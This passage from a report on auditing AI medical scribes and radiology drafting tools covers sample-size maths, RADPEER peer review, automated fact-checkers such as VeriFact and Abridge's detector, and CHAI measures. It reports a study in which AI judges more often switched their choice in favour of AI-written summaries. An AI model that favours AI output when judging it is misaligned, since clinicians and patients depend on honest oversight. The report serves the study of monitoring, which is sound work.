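These intervals are too narrow, because they treat every draft as independent, although at most 30 physicians supplied all the ratings. Some physicians may speak more clearly than others or judge more strictly, so two drafts from the same physician tend to be more alike than two drafts from different ones. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

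design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of drafts per physician, and ρ measures how similar one physician's drafts are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than drafts from different physicians) to 1 (identical). Taylor and colleagues do not report ρ. If it were 0.1, with about 12 drafts per physician, the design effect would be 2.1. The 356 drafts would provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 7.5% to 17.2%. The formula cannot correct for bias from the physicians' self-selection.

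An audit that finds no hallucinations in a sample of n notes rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. For a sample of 300, that limit is about 1%. If 1% of notes contained a hallucination, the chance of drawing 300 clean notes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A hospital that drafts 25,000 notes a month could therefore pass this audit even if almost 250 of them contained hallucinations.

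Some local evaluations are far smaller. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared only 18 pairs of notes because staff had little time to collect them before the trial began. Even if all 18 notes had been flawless, the true error rate could still have been 15%.

Measuring change is harder still. Many hospitals already track infections or falls on a control chart, which plots each month's rate and signals when it crosses a limit that chance would rarely reach. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the baseline:

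limit = p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

With a baseline of 11.5% and 100 notes a month, the limit is about 21%, so the chart signals only when at least 22 notes contain a hallucination. If the true rate doubled to 23%, the chart would signal in about 63% of months. If it rose to 15%, the chart would signal in only about 4% of months, so detecting the change would take around two years on average.

A cumulative-sum chart, another classic method for detecting change, adds up small excesses over time instead of treating each month separately. For example, a hospital that audits 100 notes a month could subtract 13 from each month's count of faulty notes, add the result to a running total that never falls below zero, and investigate when the total reaches 16. The chart would take about nine months on average to detect a rise in the share of faulty notes to 15%, and false alarms would be rare.

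A hospital that wants an answer sooner has to check more notes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ between two periods, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs this many notes in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 11.5% to 15% requires about 1,470 notes per period, four times as many as UC Davis obtained in its whole pilot. Clustering by physician would raise that number. Abou Mrad and colleagues want reports on monitoring to state the size and frequency of audits, the thresholds for action, and which changes the monitoring can detect and how quickly. With those details, a reader can tell whether a flat line on a chart means the tool is stable or the sample is too small to show a change.

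### Standing programmes

Through its Impact Monitoring Platform for AI in Clinical Care (IMPACC), UCSF has tried to decide what a health system should measure before monitoring begins. It started with measures from published studies, then asked a panel of clinicians, data scientists, AI officers and researchers to score each one from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility. A measure needed at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility to go forward. Working groups then specified the data source, the notes to sample from and the analysis.

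*Building Trust in AI Scribes* (Yazdany, Soleimani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the process produced 14 measure concepts for AI scribes, covering fairness, robustness, workflow, value and clinicians' experience. UCSF shares the detailed list only on request, so outsiders cannot easily tell how it counts hallucinations. The feasibility threshold could count against the most informative audits, since comparing notes with recordings takes a lot of staff time. UCSF's *IMPACC News* describes a shift from periodic manual checks to continuous automated monitoring, with set criteria for calling in a human reviewer.

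Duke University's SCRIBE framework (Simulation, Computational metrics, Reviewer assessment, and Intelligent Evaluations for Best practice) combines human review with other methods. In *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it on a scribe they had built from Whisper and OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 40 recordings of real visits. The visits were consultations with pregnant women about giving up smoking, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Duke proposes evaluation framework for AI scribes as VC dollars pour in*. Reviewers checked the transcripts against the audio and scored the notes on a standard form.

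Digital Health Insights' *AI scribes are everywhere in healthcare, but evaluating them is messy* (2025) describes a scribe that wrote fluently but was weaker on factual accuracy and on new medications, some of which it left out of the notes. Standard automated scores correlated only weakly with the ratings of the two reviewers (below 0.2), and the reviewers agreed with each other only 53.8% of the time. A hospital with one reviewer per note might therefore see its measured hallucination rate change when the reviewer changes, even if the scribe has not.

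SCRIBE's simulations test situations that a random sample of notes would rarely contain. The researchers inserted impossible laboratory values, such as negative potassium levels. The scribe copied them into the note without comment in 60% of cases and flagged them in 4%. Duke Health's *Duke University Sets New National Standard for Safe, Scalable AI* presents the framework as a way to monitor tools over time as well as to assess them before deployment. But the published test is a single evaluation of an in-house tool and does not show how well SCRIBE would work as a routine audit.

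Hawaii Pacific Health's medical group asked clinicians to audit their own notes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians who used the scribe Abridge from December 2024 to February 2025. The clinicians produced more than 25,600 notes and rated 494 of them. For accuracy, which included freedom from hallucinations, they gave 200 notes the top score of 5, 218 notes a 4, and 76 notes a 3 or lower.

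Those scores do not translate into a hallucination rate. About 15% of the notes had an error if only scores of 3 or below indicate one, but about 60% did if any score short of perfect does. A yes-or-no question about hallucinations, like the one at UC Davis, would have avoided this problem. The vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days, so by the end of the pilot nobody could have re-checked the notes from its first two months. Harvey and colleagues, who were mainly interested in time savings, acknowledge that self-audit is prone to bias and too limited for a thorough assessment.

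### What an audit costs and what it misses

The UC Davis form took 38 seconds because the physician already knew what had happened at the visit. An outside reviewer has to listen to the recording or read the transcript. If each note takes 15 minutes, the formula for sample size gives the following workloads:

| Change to detect | Notes per period | Review time per period |
|---|---|---|
| All hallucinations, from 11.5% to 23% | about 165 | about 41 hours |
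| Severity 4 or 5, from 2.5% to 5% | about 900 | about 225 hours |
| All hallucinations, from 11.5% to 15% | about 1,470 | about 370 hours |

A second reviewer for every note would double the hours. Most hospitals could find 41 hours a quarter, enough to detect a collapse in quality after a bad update, but few could spare 370. Even a small audit is wasted if nobody acts on the results. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Lee described monitoring after deployment as "dashboards no one has staff to act on".

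Small samples are likely to miss rare, dangerous errors. At the same workshop, Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, described a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision was to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." If an error this serious occurs once in 10,000 notes, a monthly sample of 100 notes has a 1% chance of including one, and a year of samples has an 11% chance.

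Users sometimes notice such errors first. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, a scribe whose users submitted at least 107 comments over about three months in late 2025. The problems under investigation included contamination of data between patients, with no clear cause. Even one error of this kind calls for action, whatever the overall rate.

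An overall rate can also hide a problem in one department. The UC Davis sample included only four notes from obstetrics and gynaecology. Even if all four had been free of hallucinations, the true rate in that specialty could still have been above 50%. A hospital that wants a separate rate for each specialty, or for patients who speak through an interpreter, needs an adequate sample from each group, which raises the cost of the audit.

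Still, a random sample gives an estimate of the rate with a known margin of error, which complaints and sign-off cannot. Reviewing a random sample of the notes that automated checks passed also shows how many errors the checks missed. Hospitals that use the same product could pool their audits. If fifteen hospitals each audited 100 notes a month, together they would have enough notes to detect a rise from 11.5% to 15% between one month and the next, as long as they used the same definitions and their tools received updates at the same time.

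## Peer review as radiology practises it

The third approach would put AI drafts through the peer review that radiologists have long used for one another's reports. Radiology departments already have reviewers, a scoring scale and committees that settle disputes. Hospitals also keep X-rays for years, even if they delete recordings of consultations after a week, so a colleague can later check the report against the same image.

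Radiologists also have long experience of correcting other people's drafts. In teaching hospitals, trainees on call write provisional reports, which a consultant then checks. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with the provisional report on 144 of 993 acute CT and MRI examinations (14.5%). In 56 cases (5.6% of all examinations), the disagreement was serious enough to alter the patient's management. If a department treats an AI draft like a trainee's, it can measure the draft's quality in the same way.

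### How RADPEER works

RADPEER is the most widely used review system in North America. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the specialty's professional body in the US, introduced it in 2002, and about a third of US radiologists had taken part by 2013 (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013, *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*).

The ACR's *RADPEER Instructions and FAQ* sets out the steps. A radiologist who reads a new scan looks at earlier images of the same area to see what has changed. While she has them open, she reads her colleague's report on those earlier images and scores it. Scores of 2 and 3 can carry a suffix, "a" if the discrepancy is unlikely to matter clinically and "b" if it is likely to. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* applied the scale to 1,250 CT reports that trainees had drafted, using the consultants' final reports as the standard:

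| Score | Meaning | Trainees' CT drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer agrees with the report | 1,075 (86%) |
| 2a | Understandable miss, unlikely to matter | 76 (6%) |
| 2b | Understandable miss, likely to matter | 34 (3%) |
| 3a | Radiologists should usually get this right, unlikely to matter | 24 (2%) |
| 3b | Radiologists should usually get this right, likely to matter | 41 (3%) |

The department's chair or quality committee reviews every score of 2b, 3a or 3b before the group submits it. The ACR receives code numbers instead of names, and each group can compare its scores with those of all other participants. The ACR doesn't require a minimum number of reviews and hasn't set a benchmark for an acceptable rate. RADPEER reports are confidential under Virginia law, so patients cannot look up their hospital's scores.

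The scale does not record the type of error, so an invented fracture and a missed fracture can both score 3b. A department that wanted a hallucination rate for its AI drafts would have to add a label for the error type. The scores may also arrive late. Radiologists review a report only if the patient comes back for another scan of the same area, and by then the supplier may have replaced the version of the model that wrote the draft.

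### Why the published rates are hard to trust

O'Keeffe and colleagues collected results from six earlier studies that used RADPEER scoring on an older 1-to-4 scale. Reviewers disagreed with between 2.9% and 4.4% of reports. Four of the studies also reported rates of clinically significant discrepancies, from 0.2% to 3.0%.

The rates were lower still in the researchers' own pilot at a group of outpatient clinics in Edmonton, Canada. Ten radiologists reviewed 1,705 reports and found 12 discrepancies (0.7%), ten of them clinically significant. Ten of the 12 were missed findings, such as an old spinal fracture. Only one was a false positive, in which the original radiologist had described a normal part of the kidney as a cyst. Reviewers who are used to finding omissions in colleagues' reports may have to adjust to checking for findings that software has made up as well.

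Other methods find far more errors. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites an average error rate of 3–5% in day-to-day work but about 30% in retrospective studies. The choice of cases explains part of that gap. One of the retrospective studies reviewed earlier chest X-rays of patients later found to have lung cancer, and radiologists had failed to report 40% of the lesions. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22% across 46 articles.

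RADPEER rates are probably too low. Busy radiologists skip reviews, and O'Keeffe and colleagues think they are most likely to skip the most complex cases. In their pilot, software assigned cases at random, yet reviewers left 24% of them undone, and one reviewer left 74% of theirs. Reviewers can also be lenient. In one of the earlier studies, some reports scored 1 had written criticisms that warranted a 2. At one institution, the share of reports scored 2 ranged from 0% to 7.3% across individual radiologists.

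Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. Bender and colleagues (2012), in *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings with the Radpeer system*, asked 21 raters to score a set of known discrepancies and measured their agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The raters reached 0.11. If two raters would agree 60% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.11 means they agreed about 64% of the time. Grouping the scores by whether they would trigger further review raised kappa only to 0.20. Known discrepancies are harder to agree on than routine reports, and the ACR has since shortened the scale, but reviewers still have to make the same judgements. A fall in a department's discrepancy rate from 4% to 2% may reflect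 better reports or more lenient reviewers.

### From scoring to peer learning

Many departments have replaced scoring with peer learning, in which radiologists submit instructive cases and discuss them as a group. Lee, Cohen and colleagues describe this change at the Einstein Healthcare Network in Philadelphia in *Transitioning to Peer Learning* (2021). Twice in 2018, the network's radiologists picked cases at random and scored them on a scale based on RADPEER. They found five significant discrepancies in the whole year.

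In 2019 the network dropped the scores. Radiologists instead labelled each case either a "great call", for an impressive catch, or a learning opportunity, and they submitted 416 cases. There were 146 great calls and 270 learning opportunities. The learning opportunities included 187 errors of perception, in which a radiologist misses something visible in the image, and 35 errors of cognition, in which the radiologist sees it but misjudges it. The jump from five to 416 exaggerates the change, because the 2019 figure includes great calls and minor errors, but the department still had far more errors to discuss. It anonymised the cases and doubled the number of conferences at which radiologists reviewed them. In a survey of the 22 participating diagnostic radiologists, 17 agreed that the new system gave them more opportunity to learn.

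Several of the radiologists feared that the department would use this new material to judge their performance, and the chair had to assure them that nobody would calculate error rates from it. Radiologists elsewhere have found scoring their peers "awkward" and "anxiety-provoking", as Health Imaging reported in *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization*. According to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, scoring also led radiologists to under-report errors and very rarely identified a poorly performing colleague.

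More than half of the respondents to a national survey already used peer learning, according to the ACR's *Building a Culture of Quality Improvement*, although enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. The ACR now accepts either scoring or peer learning for accreditation. Departments that choose scoring must select studies at random and produce summary statistics for each physician. Those that choose peer learning must commit to keeping the cases out of individual performance evaluations. Each year they document how many cases their radiologists submitted, how many radiologists met their participation targets, and what improvements followed, but they do not have to report an error rate.

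Peer learning cannot produce an error rate, because radiologists submit only the cases they find instructive and nobody counts the other reports they read. If submissions double, the reports may have become worse, or radiologists may have become keener to submit cases. A department that put its AI drafts through peer learning would find out what kinds of mistakes the tool makes, but not whether an update had made them more common. Scoring the drafts would give the department a number to follow over time, with all the weaknesses seen in the published rates. The ACR plans to combine peer learning and scoring in RADPEER QI, a replacement for RADPEER that its *RADPEER* page announced for summer 2026.

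### What a hallucination looks like in a radiology report

The source for a drafted radiology report is the image, plus any earlier images and clinical details the tool receives. The most obvious hallucination is an invented finding, such as a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) in a patient whose lungs are fully expanded. A draft can also invent a comparison, because radiologists often describe findings as "stable" or "improved" since the last scan, and a model trained on their reports will produce the same phrases.

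In Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, software finds the patient's most recent earlier X-ray of the same body part and places it to the left of the new one in a single input image for the AI tool. If the record contains no earlier X-ray, the left half stays black and the text prompt lists the comparison as "None". A draft report that then calls the heart "stable" refers to an earlier scan that does not exist.

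Some tools never receive an earlier scan. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* quotes an editorial pointing out that one such tool uses only the current chest X-ray. If its draft says the lungs are unchanged, nothing the tool received supports that statement.

Even when the earlier scan is real, the draft may describe the change wrongly. In one edited draft that Huang and colleagues published, the AI's wording and the radiologist's differ on whether fluid in a patient's lungs had improved or stayed the same. A reviewer might call this a misinterpretation rather than a hallucination. To settle the matter, she has to interpret both images, and another radiologist may disagree. Checking a visit note against a transcript leaves less room for disagreement because the reviewer can read what people said.

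### The Northwestern study

Huang and colleagues evaluated their tool in routine use at Northwestern University's 12-hospital health system in Illinois, from November 2023 to April 2024. The model was small by today's standards, with about 210 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It drafted reports for X-rays of any part of the body, taking a median of three seconds. A limited group of radiologists could open the draft as a template in their usual reporting software. They had to attest that they had interpreted the images themselves and amended the draft as needed.

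The main aim was to save time. The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that 22 radiologists reported with the tool against the same number that those radiologists had reported before they began using it. The average time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%, but seven of the 22 radiologists were slower on average with the drafts.

Eight radiologists reviewed 800 final reports to see whether quality suffered. Of these, 400 were on chest X-rays and 400 on X-rays of other body parts, and the AI had helped with half of each group. The reviewers first interpreted the images themselves, with earlier X-rays available, and then scored the report from 1 (disagree with most of it) to 4 (all findings appropriately reported). Like RADPEER, the scale separates errors that would change the patient's immediate care from those that would not. But the researchers drew the reports at random, and reviewers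 did not know who had written a report or whether AI had helped, so they could not favour a colleague or mark down the software.

Clinical accuracy did not differ significantly between reports written with and without AI. Reviewers also recorded why they disagreed with a report, and the two groups did not differ in omissions or in extraneous content, the category closest to hallucination. With only 400 reports in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest increase in errors, such as a rise from 5% to 7%. The reviewers all gave the same accuracy score to only 61.4% of the reports.

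Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to finished reports. There were 17 among the AI-assisted reports and 16 among the others, or about 0.14% in each group. Like complaints about visit notes, addenda record only the errors someone noticed. If 3–5% of radiology reports contain an error, addenda correct a very small share of those reports.

The peer review and the addenda both concern signed reports. To learn about the drafts, the researchers took 5,000 chest X-rays that radiologists had reported without the tool and generated a draft for each. Software then labelled the draft and the radiologist's report for 14 categories, such as pneumonia and fracture, and calculated an F1 score for each category:

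F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + findings only in the draft + findings only in the report)

The score is 1 if the two texts always agree and 0 if they never report the same finding. The average across the categories was 0.426, which was competitive with other models of the time. In a category with that score, findings that appear in only one of the texts outnumber the matches by about 2.7 to 1. The average gives rare conditions as much weight as common ones, the labelling software makes mistakes, and sometimes the draft may be right and the radiologist wrong. F1 also combines hallucinations and omissions in one number, so a hospital that wants a hallucination rate should separately report the share of findings in the drafts that the radiologist's report does not contain.

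One part of the study nearly does that for a single finding. For 11 weeks, a program searched the drafts for new pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention, without alerting anyone. It screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78. The radiologist's final report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them. The other 22 drafts described a pneumothorax that was not in the final report, so these findings were probably invented.

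Those 22 cases are 28% of the flags but 0.02% of the drafts. Neither figure is the tool's overall hallucination rate, because the program checked for one condition and was designed to ignore pneumothoraces that were tiny or already known. The drafts also missed some pneumothoraces. Radiologists identified 33 that met the program's criteria and notified the clinical team about them, and the program had flagged 24 of these. The radiologist had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain.

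The radiologist's report is also an imperfect standard. One patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. Huang and colleagues list this case among the delays that the program's flags could have prevented.

Radiologists made 31 word changes per 100 words in the median chest X-ray draft, and 63 in the median draft for other body parts. Some edits removed false statements and others only changed the style, so the edit rate does not show how many hallucinations there were. The results suggest that final reports were about as good as before because radiologists corrected the imperfect drafts. That could change if radiologists came to rely on the drafts. Huang and colleagues call for longer studies to look for drift.

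A department could check its AI drafts by withholding them for a small random share of X-rays, letting the radiologist report as usual, and comparing the two texts afterwards. The radiologist's report would then be independent of the AI, and an image would need a second reading only to settle a disagreement.

### Assess-AI, ARCH-AI and the practice parameter

Tessa Cook, who chairs the ACR's informatics commission, wrote in 2026 that models that can draft entire reports have brought radiology close to one of its most dramatic workflow changes since digital image archives and voice recognition. The ACR has two programmes for overseeing AI in radiology, but it designed both for narrower tools, most of which look for a single condition.

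In November 2024, the ACR launched Assess-AI, a registry for monitoring AI tools in clinical use. According to the ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a hospital submits the AI tool's result, the radiologist's report without identifying details, and information about the scan and the patient. A language model extracts from the report the answer to a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The registry then calculates how often the AI tool and the report agree, and the hospital can compare its figure with national benchmarks and similar facilities. The ACR calls the extracted answer "surrogate ground truth", since no radiologist has checked it, and acknowledges that the language model may itself hallucinate.

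In May 2026, the ACR listed 12 uses that the registry supported, including pneumothorax, bone age and breast density. Cook later wrote of "dozens of use cases". None of the 12 is report drafting, which the registry's method would not suit well. A radiologist who uses a drafting tool begins with the AI's text. If she leaves in an invented finding, it appears in both the draft and the final report, and the registry would count that as agreement. The tool would so score best in departments where radiologists changed its drafts the least.

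The ACR launched ARCH-AI (ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI) in June 2024. The programme recognises facilities and does not test tools. A facility must have a group that governs its use of AI and an inventory of its algorithms, among other criteria listed in AuntMinnie's *ACR launches AI quality assurance program for radiology facilities*. The facility itself attests that it meets them, according to the ACR's *ARCH AI*. Recognition therefore shows that a facility has said it has a process, but not how often its tools are wrong.

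In an early count, Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* listed 22 health systems with 965 facilities in ARCH-AI, but only four systems fully live in Assess-AI, with dozens more preparing to join. Assess-AI takes more work because a hospital has to install software and supply data continuously. Price is less of an obstacle, at $1,500 to $12,500 depending on practice size, plus a $500 registration fee. The ACR hopes to start formal accreditation for imaging AI in about 2027 and then retire ARCH-AI, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*.

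The ACR's first practice parameter for imaging AI does cover generative tools. The ACR wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, and the ACR's council approved it in May 2026. It recommends that practices use their existing peer review or peer learning programmes to examine complications and adverse events that may involve AI. This is the closest the profession has come to adopting the third approach, although this recommendation covers only cases where something may already have gone wrong. The parameter also suggests tracking how often radiologists override or modify AI output, and calls for suppliers to notify customers before deploying a new version.

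The parameter recommends extra oversight for tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate, including generative ones. When the ACR wrote it, no company was marketing a model that drafts whole imaging reports for patient care in the US. A hospital could build its own, as Northwestern did, but would have to design the monitoring as well.

### What transfers to visit notes

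A RADPEER review happens at the patient's next scan, when a radiologist has both the old image and the old report. The nearest equivalent for a visit note is the patient's next appointment, when another clinician reads the signed note. By then the supplier may well have deleted the recording of the earlier visit. The second clinician can catch invented lasting facts, such as a diagnosis of diabetes or a past operation, by asking the patient, but she has no way to find out whether anyone listened to the patient's lungs at the earlier visit.

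Colleagues could score notes properly if the hospital kept a random sample of recordings for them. This would be a sample audit by clinicians, and it could use RADPEER's suffix for clinical significance unchanged. The distinction between a 2 and a 3 would need new wording, because "understandable miss" makes little sense for something a language model invented. Reviewers could instead score whether a clinician reading the draft with ordinary care should have noticed the error. A garbled drug name would then score 3, and an invented but plausible reason for a dose change would score 2. Because agreement among RADPEER's raters is low, hospitals should first test any such scale on a shared set of notes.

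Peer learning is easier to copy because it needs neither a random sample nor a complete archive. A GP who deletes an invented allergy from a draft note could submit the draft as a "great call", and colleagues would learn what to look for at their next meeting. The software would have to keep the draft after the GP signs the corrected note. Clinicians may also find it less awkward to report the software's mistakes than a colleague's, unless a colleague has signed the note containing the mistake. For those cases, a hospital would need to promise, as Einstein's radiologists wanted, that nobody will use the material to judge performance.

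Discharge summaries and chart summaries resemble radiology reports more closely, because their source stays in the record. When a patient returns to hospital, the admitting doctor can compare the last discharge summary with the chart it summarises and score it much as a radiologist scores an old report. She needs to see the chart as it stood when the AI wrote the summary, since a later correction could make a faithful sentence look like a hallucination.

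## Checking every note by software

The fourth approach is to have software check every AI draft against its source. The main argument for it is that there are too many drafts for people to check. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, cites a test in which physicians took about ten minutes to evaluate a summary of a patient's record, while a language model took 22 seconds. A single vendor's system drafts a million or more notes each week, and at ten minutes per note, checking them all would take more than 4,000 full-time reviewers.

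Checking every note matters most for rare, dangerous errors such as "Continue tacrolimus", which a monthly sample of 100 notes would almost certainly miss. Software that checks every note will process the one containing the error, and can do so before the clinician signs it, but whether it flags the error depends on its accuracy.

### From draft to verdict

VeriFact, a system from Stanford, checks a summary of a hospital stay against the patient's record (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, *VeriFact*, 2025).

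The software first splits the summary into separate claims, because a long sentence can be partly right. "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock" is one such claim. A language model does the splitting and sometimes makes mistakes. For example, from a sentence that listed several tests and results, it extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye.

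The software has already split the record into short facts in the same way. For each claim, it then retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts as evidence. The number of facts retrieved affected accuracy more than any other setting, and accuracy was still rising at 50. A tool that checks visit notes can often skip this step because a transcript is usually short enough to give to the model whole.

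Next, an AI judge compares the claim with the evidence and labels it Supported, Not Supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or Not Addressed (absent from the record). The record showed that doctors had intubated this patient for a procedure, so the judge labelled the claim about septic shock Not Supported. It labelled 27 of the summary's 30 claims Supported, two Not Supported and one Not Addressed.

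A hospital can use these labels to show doubtful claims to the clinician, have software correct them, or count them to estimate a hallucination rate. For example, the detector in *CuraView* (2026) flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29.2%) in discharge summaries that a medical language model had written for 25 patients. The paper calls this a screening estimate because no physician checked the flags.

### How often AI judges agree with clinicians

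Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on the records of 100 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Each patient had one summary by a clinician and one by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements from these summaries, which took 1,618 hours, and the majority label became the reference standard. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final dataset, reduced to 13,070 statements, as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*.

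VeriFact matched the reference label for 92.7% of sentences in the AI-written summaries, while clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. For single claims, the figures were 88.8% and 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But they compared VeriFact with a majority label, which removes many individual errors, and compared clinicians with each other. A single clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with a colleague.

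High overall agreement can also hide poor detection of unsupported claims. If 90% of claims are supported, a program that approves everything will be right 90% of the time. The clinicians also found it hard to agree on unsupported claims. When at least one of the three labelled a claim from an AI summary Not Supported, agreement was only 34%. Selecting claims this way automatically lowers agreement, but if the errors had been obvious, all three clinicians would usually have objected.

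VeriFact did worse on text written by clinicians, who often knew things missing from the record. Chung and colleagues expect the same problem when a clinician edits an AI draft, with agreement falling from 88.8% towards 79.2%. A hospital that runs such a judge should therefore expect more false alarms on signed notes than on drafts.

The newest large test is less favourable. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with expert reviewers on documents from a German university hospital. It used models that a hospital can run on its own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers. All six date from 2025, so current models may do better.

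In one task, models looked for errors in letters to cancer patients and found between 13% and 90% of the clinical errors. The model that found 90% agreed least with the experts overall, which suggests that it raised many false alarms. A version of the same model that reasons before answering was more often right when it flagged something, but found only 62% of the errors.

Pakull and colleagues also asked the models to choose between pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by an AI. When they swapped the order, the models reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases. The reversals favoured the AI's summary more often than the person's. Pakull and colleagues conclude that AI judges are not a safe substitute for experts on German clinical texts.

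Judges seem to do better on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted an AI system's exchanges with surgical patients into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. Such results may not hold for a new type of document. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), from Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, clinical staff assessed summaries alongside an AI judge. The paper considers cases in which the judge may be less accurate than the model that wrote the summary.

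### Why the same method misses omissions

VeriFact starts from the claims in the draft, so it cannot find what the draft leaves out. A hospital could also ask the judge whether anything important is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested that approach on 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was clean, and in the other the researchers had removed a fact (298 pairs) or added or altered one (202 pairs).

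Researchers tested eight versions of a software judge, varying the instruction, the answer format and the number of times they queried it. When a flawed note contained added or altered content, the judges ranked it below the clean version of the same note 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. The task is harder in a hospital, which has no clean version for comparison. Of the versions that scored notes from 0 to 10, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones.

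The check worked better in reverse, when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, because it had something specific to search for. One system built this way detected 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes. A single long prompt that followed the same procedure detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

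The researchers work at Composo, which runs a commercial AI judge, and their own product did little better than chance on omissions (52%). At UC Davis, physicians found omissions in more drafts than hallucinations, so a hospital that uses an AI judge to measure its hallucination rate still needs another way to measure omissions.

### Abridge's detector

Some vendors build checking into the scribe. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes a detector that checks each note before the clinician sees it. "Confabulation" is Abridge's word for an unsupported claim.

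The detector is a language model that Abridge trained on more than 50,000 examples. It assesses how well the conversation supports each claim and writes out its reasons. Abridge's guidelines define five levels of support (directly supported, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned and contradicted) and, for unsupported claims, three levels of severity (major, moderate and minimal). A second system then corrects or deletes each flagged claim, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In Abridge's example, a patient says he takes Prozac and then corrects himself to Lexapro. The first draft lists Prozac, and the system changes it to Lexapro.

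Abridge reports that the detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims in an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model long since surpassed by newer ones. The benchmark has more than 10,000 realistic encounters and includes claims altered to make them unsupported. Abridge built the benchmark and ran the test itself, and it names no outside tester. Physicians contributed over a thousand hours of annotation and validation across the company's internal work.

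The company also gives no false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged every sentence would catch 100% of hallucinations, so the 97% means little without that rate. False alarms matter more here than in a tool that only warns the clinician, because the second system might delete a true statement from the note. The 97% also doesn't show how many hallucinations remain in the notes clinicians receive, which depends on how many the first draft contained and how well the second system repaired them.

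The "reasonable inference" level also affects any count. If a doctor and patient discuss metformin and blood sugar tests, and the note mentions diabetes, Abridge classes the statement as a reasonable inference even though nobody said the word. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from a vendor's research team, argues that judges should accept inferences that clinicians accept. Fox and colleagues report that accepting them cut the flagged rate on one set of notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. A hospital comparing two vendors' detectors would need to know which inferences each one accepts.

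### The Coalition for Health AI's measures

A hospital also needs measures that do not depend on the vendor. The framework from CHAI defines several that apply after deployment:

| Measure | What it counts | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical Note Safety Error Rate | Errors that could cause moderate or severe harm | Drafts should be well below the 3.0 per case found in simulated visits |
| Clinically Significant Error Proportion | Share of notes with at least one clinically significant error | Zero known errors at sign-off |
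| Medical Term Recall Rate | Share of relevant medical terms in a correct transcript that the tool captures | At least 90%, as a local target before deployment |
| Contextual omission rate | Share of important social or personal details that the note omits | Falling over time |
| Word error gap | Difference in word error rate between groups of patients | At most 10 percentage points |
| Length change | Difference between the AI's word count and the physician's, as a share of the physician's | None set |

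Software can calculate the length change on its own. The first two measures come closest to a hallucination rate, although they also include omissions and other errors. CHAI's definitions of both rely on professional review. CHAI wants separate recall figures for medications, allergies, diagnoses and other types of term, because a good average could hide missed drug names. Measuring recall also requires people to prepare a correct transcript.

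A hospital can use an AI judge to extend these measures to every note only if it knows how often the judge is wrong. It needs to know both the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of hallucinations the judge flags, and its specificity, which is the share of supported statements it does not flag.

### How many flags are right

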